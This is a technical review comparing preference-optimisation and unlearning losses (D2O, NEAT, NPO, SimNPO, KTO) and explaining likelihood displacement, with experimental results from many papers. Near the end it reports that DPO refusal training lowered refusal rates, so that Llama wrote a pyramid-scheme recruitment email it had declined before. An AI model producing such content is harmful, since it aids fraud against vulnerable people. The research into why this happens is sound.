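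With $K = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta$, the loss is the DPO loss with a model-written response as the preferred one. With $K = 11$, each anchor gets one eleventh of the upward push that the preferred response would get in DPO, while the bad response still gets the full downward push. If one anchor is toxic, the other ten dilute its effect on that update.

Ordinary DPO could also dilute it by pairing each of the 11 anchors with the same bad response. At the start of training, the average gradient over those 11 pairs would be identical to D2O's. The methods diverge later because DPO gives each pair its own weight, which is larger when the preferred response has become less likely.

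Suppose training has lowered the bad response's log-probability by 20 and raised that of each of ten good anchors by 5. The toxic anchor resembles the bad response, so its log-probability has fallen by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives the toxic anchor's pair a weight of 0.38 and each good pair a weight of 0.08, so the toxic text gets the strongest push towards higher probability. D2O gives every anchor the same weight, 0.09, because only the average of their log-probability changes enters the sigmoid.

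Duan and colleagues also present a theorem relating D2O to DPO. DPO estimates the probability that a person would prefer one response to another, while D2O calculates a single probability from the average scores. According to the theorem, D2O's probability is at least as high as the average of DPO's estimates over every pairing of a model response with a bad response.

The proof assumes that the sigmoid of an average is never smaller than the average of the sigmoids. That holds when all the inputs are positive, but it can fail when some are negative. For inputs of −4 and 0, the sigmoid of the average is 0.12 and the average of the sigmoids is 0.26. With $\alpha = \beta$, the D2O loss is still never higher than the average DPO loss over the same pairs, because the logarithm of the sigmoid is concave everywhere.

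D2O is therefore the more lenient objective. Its loss can be low when the anchors score higher than the bad response on average, even if a few score lower. That is sensible if those few are toxic, but it doesn't prove that the trained model will be safer.

### The Alpaca experiment

Duan and colleagues ran their main test on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA. They used 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with one harmful response and 11 anchors per prompt. Two reward models trained on SafeRLHF data scored the results for harmfulness and helpfulness, on scales with no fixed range. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's responses with the original Alpaca's. The table shows the main results.

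| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on harmful responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| SFT on human-preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| SFT on the prompted anchors | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| DPO on 14,000 human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on all 297,000 human-labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
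| DPO on Alpaca's responses, labelled by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | −10.43 | 45.5% |
| DPO on anchors and human-labelled harmful responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

D2O reduced harmfulness the most and had the highest win rate, well ahead of DPO trained on the full human-labelled dataset. The win rate favours safety because GPT-4 was instructed to prioritise harmlessness, so a cautious response could beat a more useful one. Duan and colleagues also had two annotators rate responses to 200 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The annotators rated D2O's responses the least harmful and about as helpful as those of DPO trained on the full dataset.

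The strongest evidence against human-preferred targets comes from two of the DPO runs. Both used human-labelled harmful responses for the same 14,000 prompts, but one used human-preferred responses as the good examples and the other used anchors. Harmfulness was lower in the run with anchors (−2.97, compared with −1.02) and helpfulness was higher (−11.88, compared with −13.39). That run also had 11 good examples per prompt instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

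Duan and colleagues also compare that run with the one labelled by GPT-3.5, which scored only −0.73 on harmfulness. They conclude that human labels on bad answers are especially informative. This comparison is weaker because the GPT-3.5 run had a single pair of responses per prompt, while the other had 11 anchors written under moral instructions. The labels could matter less than the quality and number of good examples.

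Averaging seems to have made a modest difference. One variant calculated the loss separately for each anchor and then averaged the losses, much as DPO would. It reached −3.39 on harmfulness and won 58.7% of comparisons, not far below D2O. This estimate is uncertain because Duan and colleagues print the same harmfulness, helpfulness and general quality scores for an unrelated variant, which may be a copying mistake.

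The size of the gain also depended on the settings. The main results used 0.1 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With both at 0.15, harmfulness reached only −2.25, worse than DPO on the full dataset, and helpfulness dropped to −14.52.

Helpfulness also fell in the main experiment, from −11.86 to −13.17, and Duan and colleagues list the drop in helpfulness among their limitations. Wang and colleagues wrote in their survey that the D2O experiments showed "an improvement in helpfulness", which is wrong for Alpaca-7B, the model they were describing. The revised survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), no longer includes this claim in its discussion of D2O.

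Some of the sample responses suggest how the D2O model lost helpfulness. When a user asked for the most obscene word, Alpaca and the DPO model gave one, while the D2O model declined and called the question inappropriate. The D2O model did better on a more dangerous request, refusing to explain how to bug a roommate's laptop for blackmail. The DPO model objected to illegal activity but then recommended monitoring software.

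### Where the improvement comes from

Duan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Harmfulness was −4.21 when they wrote all the anchors beforehand, so generating new ones during training made almost no difference. Removing the moral instructions eliminated about 95% of the improvement, with harmfulness falling only from 1.36 to 1.09.

They then removed the anchors and trained only against the bad responses, using a loss equal to the NPO loss up to a constant factor. Harmfulness reached −0.91, so training without anchors worked better than training with unprompted ones. This is probably because Alpaca often complies with harmful requests unless told not to. Many unprompted anchors would then resemble the bad responses, and training would raise and lower the probability of similar text at the same time.

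People therefore still helped define a good answer, through 11 short instructions that the model used to generate about 154,000 target responses. This takes far less effort than writing or choosing those responses by hand, but D2O works only as well as the model can follow the instructions.

SFT on the anchors tests whether the model could simply copy its own prompted answers, without the bad responses. On Alpaca, it reduced harmfulness much less than D2O did, to −1.44. It also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.6 to 27.0, while D2O left the score unchanged. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SFT, which made three passes over the data to D2O's one and used a learning rate 100 times higher. Those settings could explain much of the lost knowledge.

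On Phi-3-mini, however, plain SFT on prompted responses did better than D2O. Microsoft had already trained this 3.8-billion-parameter model with SFT and DPO, and its harmfulness score started at −14.93. D2O lowered that score to −15.13 and raised helpfulness from −4.02 to −2.16, while SFT reached −15.50 and −0.80 and had a higher win rate. On Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model whose harmfulness score started at 5.61, D2O again did much better, reaching −3.81 against −0.71 for SFT.

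Human-labelled bad answers seem most useful when a model still gives many harmful answers. Alpaca and the small Qwen model did, but Phi-3-mini already gave few. Most current chat models have had safety training too, so the Phi-3-mini result is probably the better guide to how much D2O would help them.

Better targets helped Phi-3-mini. Duan and colleagues had the model correct its own responses, used GPT-4o to check their quality, and ran D2O again with the improved targets. Harmfulness barely moved, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. They attribute this to the extra guidance that good examples give about what people want. D2O doesn't need human-written targets, but it still depends on a source of good ones.

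### Generating the bad answers too

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, had the model write the bad answers as well. They worried that the rejected responses in HH weren't bad enough to teach a model what to avoid. Using a reward model, they found that only about a quarter of pairs differed by more than one point, and fewer than 0.5% by more than five. Duan and colleagues also started from the small differences between responses in HH, but they worried that the preferred responses were too harmful to copy.

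Their method, NEAT, uses two prompts during training. One asks for helpful and harmless answers, and the other tells the model to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot" that gives deliberately misleading replies. A reward model scores the new responses along with those already in the dataset. The loss then combines three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NEAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{best}}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{worst}})$$

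The first part trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring response. The ranking part penalises the model whenever it gives a lower-scoring response a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-scoring one. The last part applies gradient ascent to the lowest-scoring response. This part has no lower bound, so the other two have to keep the model stable.

Qiao and colleagues write that human raters filter the generated bad answers, but in the algorithm they give, the reward model does all the scoring. NEAT thus uses a reward model in place of the one human label that D2O keeps. Its target is also more explicit than D2O's, because it applies full SFT to the best response.

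On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, NEAT had an average reward score of −3.43, compared with −4.05 for DPO and −3.91 for RRHF, an earlier method that combines a similar ranking loss with SFT. A version that used the positive prompt to generate responses scored −2.56, improving on NEAT by more than NEAT improved on RRHF. As with D2O, much of the benefit seems to come from prompting the model to answer well.

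The evidence for NEAT is thinner than for D2O. Qiao and colleagues say the scores show that NEAT optimises well against the given reward model, but this doesn't establish whether people would like the responses more. Their other check used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on only 30 prompts, where NEAT beat DPO 20 times, lost 6 and tied 4. They didn't compare NEAT with D2O or test human-labelled bad answers against generated ones.

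Two papers from 2026 explore related ideas, but both still use good examples. *DEFT* (2026) also works with distributions, but its distributions count how often each token appears in good and bad responses. It subtracts one from the other to find the tokens most typical of each side, then uses this difference to filter training data and guide the model.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) uses a model's misaligned answers as the dispreferred responses in a loss that includes DPO. Adding the preference pairs made fine-tuning take only about 3% longer. Attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, without any negative examples, failed. This supports Duan and colleagues' view that a model can learn something from bad answers that it doesn't learn from good ones, but the training still paired each bad answer with a good one.

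## The case for training on bad answers alone

D2O and NEAT both gave the model good answers to imitate. The NPO loss uses only bad ones. Zhang and colleagues designed it for unlearning, where it is hard to say what a good answer would be.

### The unlearning task

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data. If a language model was trained on that data, the sure way to comply is to retrain the model without it, which costs far too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model to make it behave like the retrained one, both on the data it should forget (the forget set) and on everything else (the retain set).

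If asked where a private person was born, a model retrained without her biography would probably guess a plausible city. No particular city is the right training target, and a stock "I don't know" would also differ from what the retrained model would write. But the memorised answer is already in the training data, so a method that trains only on undesired responses has all the material it needs.

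Gradient ascent can train on bad answers alone, but its unbounded loss leads to catastrophic collapse. When Zhang and colleagues used it alone, even forgetting improved only briefly, then got worse. By then the model was producing gibberish, whereas a model retrained without the unwanted data would have answered in ordinary sentences.

### Dropping the preferred response from DPO

Zhang and colleagues started from the DPO loss, treated each response in the forget set as a dispreferred one and left out the preferred term. This gives

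$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\beta \log \rho(y)\big)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\big(1 + \rho(y)^{\beta}\big)\right]$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the same probability ratio as in DPO, and the reference model is the model before unlearning. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 13.9 for every response. It approaches zero as the response becomes less likely and can't go any lower.

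The constant $\beta$ controls how much the new loss differs from gradient ascent. When $\beta$ is very small, $\rho(y)^\beta$ is approximately $1 + \beta \log \rho(y)$, and therefore

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + \rho(y)^{\beta}\big) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log \rho(y)$$

The first term on the right is a constant. The second is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ minus a number that training cannot change. Only the log-probability of the response is left to minimise, and this is the gradient ascent loss.

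For larger values of $\beta$, the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each response:

$$W(y) = \frac{2\rho(y)^{\beta}}{1 + \rho(y)^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when $\rho(y) = 1$, and shrinks towards zero as the response becomes less likely. The table shows how quickly this happens with $\beta = 0.1$. Its last two columns are calculated by assuming that a full-strength update lowers the response's log-probability by 1.

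| Log of $\rho(y)$ | Weight, gradient ascent | Weight, NPO loss | Updates needed, gradient ascent | Updates needed, NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| −100 | 1 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

If each token in a 20-token answer began with a probability of 0.9, a log-ratio of −10 means the typical token's probability has fallen to about 0.55. At −50 it has fallen to about 0.07, so the model is very unlikely to produce the answer, and training barely pushes its probability down any further.

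Zhang and colleagues also proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under the NPO loss, which they call exponentially slower.

The theorem covers only a two-class logistic regression model with no more examples to forget than parameters. The examples must also be nearly at right angles to each other, so that forgetting one barely affects the rest. Sentences in a language model don't meet this condition, since a biography to forget and a biography to keep share most of their phrasing. The distance in the theorem measures only how far the model's scores have moved on the forgotten examples, so the theorem explains why the penalty fades but not why the model's other abilities should survive.

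### Forgetting fictitious authors

The main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark built around 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They also trained models without the data on those authors, to see how a model would behave if it had never learned about them.

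TOFU measures success by forget quality, which is based on a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. The truth ratio is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one, after adjusting for length. It is low if the model still knows the answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution, then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

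A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, and a test with few questions often fails to detect one. The test uses 40 questions when the model must forget 1% of the authors and 300 sampled questions at the 10% level, so a high p-value is easier to get in the smaller task.

The other measure, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores for the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. It falls sharply if any one score is close to zero.

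At 1%, some older methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. At 5%, only versions of the NPO loss did. At 10%, only the NPO loss combined with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. The methods it beat included DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred response and SFT on the same kind of reply. Models trained in these two ways tended to say they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions too, whereas models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors.

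Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This favours gradient ascent, whose forget quality in the 1% task peaked at the sixth update and then fell. Someone using it would have to know when to stop. With the NPO loss, forget quality levelled off after several epochs and stayed there, and this stability is probably the most useful property of NPO.

### The retain loss

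The method that succeeded at 10% did not train on bad answers alone. Its full loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The retain loss is ordinary SFT on data the model should keep, weighted by $\lambda$. This data doesn't include better answers to the questions about forgotten authors, though it has plenty of good answers to similar questions about other authors.

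Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 in the 10% task. Utility rose throughout. Surprisingly, forget quality also improved until $\lambda$ reached 2, then declined. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while the penalty removes the specific facts, and that together these resemble a retrained model more closely than forgetting alone does.

The retain loss mattered more as the share of authors to forget grew. With both parts weighted equally, the combined method was the only one to pass the threshold when forgetting 20% or 30% of the authors, but at 50% its forget quality was about 0.001. Tuning $\lambda$ to 5 for the 50% task and 12 for the 90% task brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55 in both.

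These last results are less impressive than they look. For every task above 10%, Zhang and colleagues still measured forgetting on the standard 10% subset, because TOFU's paraphrased and wrong answers were available for the authors in that subset. At a weight of 12, the training also relies very heavily on good answers.

Another benchmark, MUSE, tests whether a model can forget a collection of news articles or the Harry Potter books, and measures utility with questions about related text that the model should remember. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues found in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) that the NPO loss alone reduced utility to zero on both collections. With a retain loss added, utility was 42.4 on the news articles, compared with 54.6 for the original model, and 10.6 on the books, compared with 69.4.

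In this setting, the bounded loss did not prevent collapse, and the retain loss only partly prevented it. Researchers now routinely include a retain loss. *TULIP* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, both include one when they use the NPO loss as a baseline.

### Bias from the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to repair NPO, shares three of the NPO paper's four authors. It argues that the reference model is a poor guide to how much a response still needs forgetting. The NPO loss measures how far each response's probability has fallen from its value under the reference model. A response that the model barely remembered therefore gets the same initial push as one it had memorised, and training may suppress the first much more than necessary while the model still remembers the second.

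Experiments on TOFU gave some evidence of this. When the 5% forget set was split by length, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer answers and 0.58 for the shorter ones. Forget quality was close to zero on strongly memorised answers. The weight $W$ is also near 1 for almost every response during the first epoch, because the model has hardly changed from the reference model. The NPO loss therefore behaves much like gradient ascent in that period, and may do much of its damage to utility before the weight falls.

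Their replacement, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The full version also subtracts a margin inside the sigmoid, but Fan and colleagues usually set it to zero. The weight on each response's gradient becomes

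$$W'(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar{p}^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the response's tokens (strictly, their geometric mean). With $\beta = 3.5$, a well-memorised answer with $\bar{p} = 0.9$ starts with a weight of 0.82 divided by its length. For a half-remembered answer with $\bar{p} = 0.3$, the figure is 0.03 divided by its length. Under the NPO loss, both would start at 1. Dividing by length also stops long answers from dominating the update merely because they contain more tokens.

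On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58, with a retain loss in both cases. The difference is small. Forget quality is a p-value, and once the test no longer distinguishes two models, a higher value is weak evidence of better forgetting.

The same results show that both losses made the model forget a good deal about fictitious authors it was supposed to remember. On these retained authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47 with the NPO loss and to 0.54 with SimNPO. Scores on real authors and world facts hardly moved and kept the average up, so a utility of 0.57 looks only slightly worse than the original model's 0.62.

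SimNPO's advantage is clearer on the MUSE books, where Fan and colleagues measured a utility of 48.3, compared with 23.7 for the NPO loss. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap there. On the news articles, however, their SimNPO model still reproduced much of the text it should have forgotten. It scored 35.3 for verbatim recall, whereas Fan and colleagues had reported 2.3 and a retrained model scores about 20. Results for this loss evidently depend a lot on tuning.

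The reference model also helped limit how far the trained model drifts from its original state. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that the SimNPO loss, which drops the reference model, has no such limit. In the paper's experiments, SimNPO severely reduced utility even with a retain loss.

### Penalising only the private words

Another criticism is that NPO penalises the whole response even when only part of it is undesired. In the sentence "She was born in Lisbon", only the last word is private, but the NPO loss also lowers the probability of "was born in", which the model needs for other biographies.

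Zhou and colleagues blamed this for much of the over-forgetting they saw. In their TOFU experiment, training with the NPO loss reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. They tried two ways of separating unwanted words from general ones. First, they asked ChatGPT to label the words. Second, they hid each word in turn and had DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the question and the rest of the answer. They counted a word as general if DistilBERT guessed it correctly, because such a word was unlikely to be secret.

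Applying the NPO loss only to the unwanted words helped, but utility still fell by 74%. The model became worse at predicting the general words even though the penalty no longer applied to them. Zhou and colleagues therefore added SFT on the general words. They also replaced the NPO loss with a penalty on the raw scores of the unwanted tokens, because a token's probability can fall just because the scores of other tokens rise.

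The combined method kept about 70% utility when forgetting 10% of TOFU, with the highest forget quality of the methods tested. On MUSE, its utility without a retain loss was zero on both the news and the books, as was that of the NPO loss. With a retain loss, its utility reached 43.7 on the news and 40.2 on the books, although the news model could still answer many questions about the articles it was meant to forget. More precise penalties reduce the damage in some tasks, but they have not removed the need for retain data.

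### Unpaired feedback

Pairs of responses are also inconvenient outside unlearning. A user who marks a chatbot's answer as bad rarely writes a better one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is an alignment method for this kind of unpaired feedback, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it as a baseline for TOFU. Their version, which uses only undesired responses, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(z - \beta \log \rho(y)\big)\right]$$

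Here $z$ is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the reference model on the prompts in the forget set. If $z$ is zero, this is the NPO loss. As the model drifts and $z$ grows, the penalty fades sooner than in NPO. At a log-ratio of −10 with $\beta = 0.1$, the NPO weight is 0.54. If the divergence has reached 20, so that $z = 2$, and $z$ is treated as fixed during the update, the KTO weight is about 0.09.

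This extra caution did not help on TOFU, where KTO failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05 at either 5% or 10%, with or without a retain loss. Zhou and colleagues also found that its forget quality was close to zero at 10% on both Llama models they tested. Part of the problem may be that Zhang and colleagues estimated $z$ from the change in the probability of "I don't know" answers.

These are poor tests of KTO as an alignment method. They leave out responses that people liked, and they measure how closely the model matches a retrained one, not how good its answers are.

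The closest thing to an alignment test of the NPO loss itself is Duan and colleagues' experiment without anchors, which made Alpaca safer but reduced harmfulness less than half as much as D2O did. Zhang and colleagues left uses beyond unlearning to future work. NPO's success at unlearning may not carry over to those uses, because unlearning counts a wrong guess about a forgotten author as a success, even though users normally need correct answers.

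### The NPO loss in later comparisons

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU under the same conditions. The researchers tried to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget 10% of the benchmark's fictional authors, and gave each method 27 tuning runs. The table shows five of the methods, all with a term that protects retained data. RMU works on the model's internal representations and does not penalise output probabilities.

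| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO loss | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods overall, with the NPO loss far behind. Without the privacy score, gradient ascent rose from last to first, the NPO loss rose to fourth, and SimNPO fell to sixth.

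The privacy score explains the reversal. It is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. The score is high when these attacks work about as well as they would on a retrained model. A retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it can get some answers partly right by chance or from general knowledge. Training with the NPO loss raised the forgetting score well past that level, to 0.52. An unusually improbable answer also reveals that someone tried to remove it.

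The tuning may partly explain this. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because developers usually have no retrained model to check privacy against. This favours settings that forget too much. The NPO loss might have scored better on privacy with gentler settings, although SimNPO stayed near the retrained model's level when tuned the same way. Dorna and colleagues also caution that different ranking schemes produce very different winners. For someone who only wants the model to stop giving the answers, the relevant column is the last one, where the NPO loss does well and preserves almost all of the model's utility.

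*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested the NPO loss on models that handle both images and text. The loss was a stable and competitive baseline, though weaker than the paper's own method of removing selected neurons. It worked better on questions that came with an image than on text-only questions about the same people.

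In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They measured the damage separately for the hazardous knowledge, harmless knowledge from the same fields, and general text. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so a large increase means that the model can no longer predict such text.

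| Method | Accuracy lost, hazardous questions | Accuracy lost, neighbouring questions | Increase in perplexity, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | about 1,000-fold |
| NPO loss | 29% | 16% | 1.1-fold |
| SimNPO | 32% | 23% | 1.1-fold |
| RMU | 48% | 28% | none |

Gradient ascent ruined the model, while the two newer losses left its performance on general text almost intact, which supports the main claim for the NPO loss. But the NPO-trained model's perplexity on harmless text about biology and computer security rose by a factor of around $10^{30}$, nearly as much as on hazardous text from the same fields. Its ability to predict ordinary writing on these subjects had collapsed, even though it could still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly.

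Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much training changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its individual weights. With the NPO loss, sensitivity changed by about 6% for hazardous text and 12% for neighbouring text, with wide margins of error. The pattern reversed on MUSE, where sensitivity changed by 13% for the books and 0.03% for related text. A plausible reason is that the plot of a novel is easier to separate from related text than dangerous biology is from the rest of biology.

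## The case for keeping a good answer in the loss

Because probabilities sum to one, when a penalty makes one response less probable, the probability it loses goes to other responses. The NPO loss does not specify which ones, and this matters much more in translation than in unlearning. Critics of pure penalties therefore want the loss to specify where the probability goes. Their main evidence is likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses under DPO.

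### A loss that fixes only a difference

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can be the same for very different outcomes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.474 whether $\log \rho(y_w)$ and $\log \rho(y_l)$ are +2 and −3 or −5 and −10. The preferred response is about seven times as probable as before training in the first case, but has less than 1% of its original probability in the second. The weight on the update is also the same, so the loss does nothing extra to restore the preferred response's probability in the second case.

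Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, add that the loss can approach its minimum at almost any probability of the preferred response, as long as the probability of the dispreferred response goes to zero. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-written scores. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell, with the dispreferred response's falling faster, and the two responses' combined share of the probability shrank. The model was trained on the data 100 times over, far more than is normal, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these changes than of their size.

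### Where the probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses how penalising one response affects the others. Suppose a model can give only three responses, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Penalising a response by gradient ascent lowers its raw score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is its probability, and raises the score of each other response in proportion to that other response's probability. With a step of size 1, penalising the third response changes the scores by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The table gives the probabilities after rescaling.

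| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After penalising the third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| After penalising the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Penalising the least likely response also lowers the probability of the second most likely one. The second response's score rose, but the most likely response's score rose twice as much, so the most likely response gained all the probability the other two lost. Penalising the most likely response works much better, because both alternatives gain probability.

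For small steps, an unpenalised response gains probability only if its probability plus that of the penalised response exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. In the example this sum is 0.46, and the second and third responses together have only 0.40, so penalising either one lowers the other. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.95, the sum is at least 0.90, so a penalty on a rare token lowers the probability of every other token except the most likely one. But a penalty on the most likely token raises every alternative, because the sum of squares can't exceed that token's probability.

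Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and proved for logistic regression that the most likely unpenalised output always gains probability. The effect explains why, in their DPO experiments, a range of responses similar to the preferred and dispreferred ones all became less likely. The probability had moved to whatever the model already favoured at each token, which may be why models sometimes repeat simple phrases after preference training.

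The effect also helps to explain why penalties work better on on-policy responses. A response the model has just generated usually consists of tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability, so the penalty acts more like the last row of the table. Responses by people or other models contain more tokens that the model would rarely generate, so penalising them is riskier than reinforcement learning on the model's own wrong answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the push on the dispreferred response remains large and noisy.

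*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a counterintuitive remedy based on this account. Before DPO, developers train the model on an extended dataset that raises the probability of the dispreferred responses. The penalty on those responses during DPO then lowers the probability of other responses more slowly.

The three-response example also supports keeping a preferred response in the loss. When DPO is used with the second response preferred to the third, it pushes the second up and the third down, and the side effects of these pushes on the other scores cancel. The same step size then gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03, a clear gain for the preferred response. The cancellation is exact only when both pushes act on the same context, and longer responses have different contexts after the first word where they differ. A real model's responses also share internal features,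 so lowering one can lower another.

### From "No" to "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested how far this sharing can go. They gave small models a statement and asked for a one-word answer on whether the model would say it. After a round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred and one dispreferred word. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell, on average, from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

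Their explanation concerns the vector that a model stores for each token. The model scores a token by comparing this vector with its internal representation of the text so far. DPO moves that representation along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. In Gemma-2B, the difference had a length of 0.16 in the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training therefore pushed the representation mainly in a direction unrelated to "No", and any word whose vector pointed that way could become more likely.

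Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The one-word results are less alarming than they first appear, because the figures give the largest fall between any two steps of training. The catastrophic phase was brief in the OLMo runs, where "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 other forms of "no", such as the lower-case word, had replaced it among the top gainers. Llama's "Sure" ended training 0.86 above its starting probability.

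For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by this score, took 512 pairs at each of five levels and trained on each group separately. The more similar the two responses in a pair were, the more the probability of the preferred response fell, while in the least similar group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these drops.

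### Refusal training that made a model refuse less

Razin and colleagues' most worrying experiment concerned safety training. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and used 85% of them for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled the responses, and refusals counted as preferred. Both models already had some safety training, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. In those cases, a reward model picked the better refusal.

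Penalising the second-best refusal made refusing in general less likely. After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Test prompts showed similar drops. For example, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote one.

These responses were all on-policy, so sampling from the model is not enough to prevent displacement when the two responses are nearly the same. However, the researchers used a fairly aggressive learning rate, the highest at which the loss still fell and 50 times the rate in their one-word tests.

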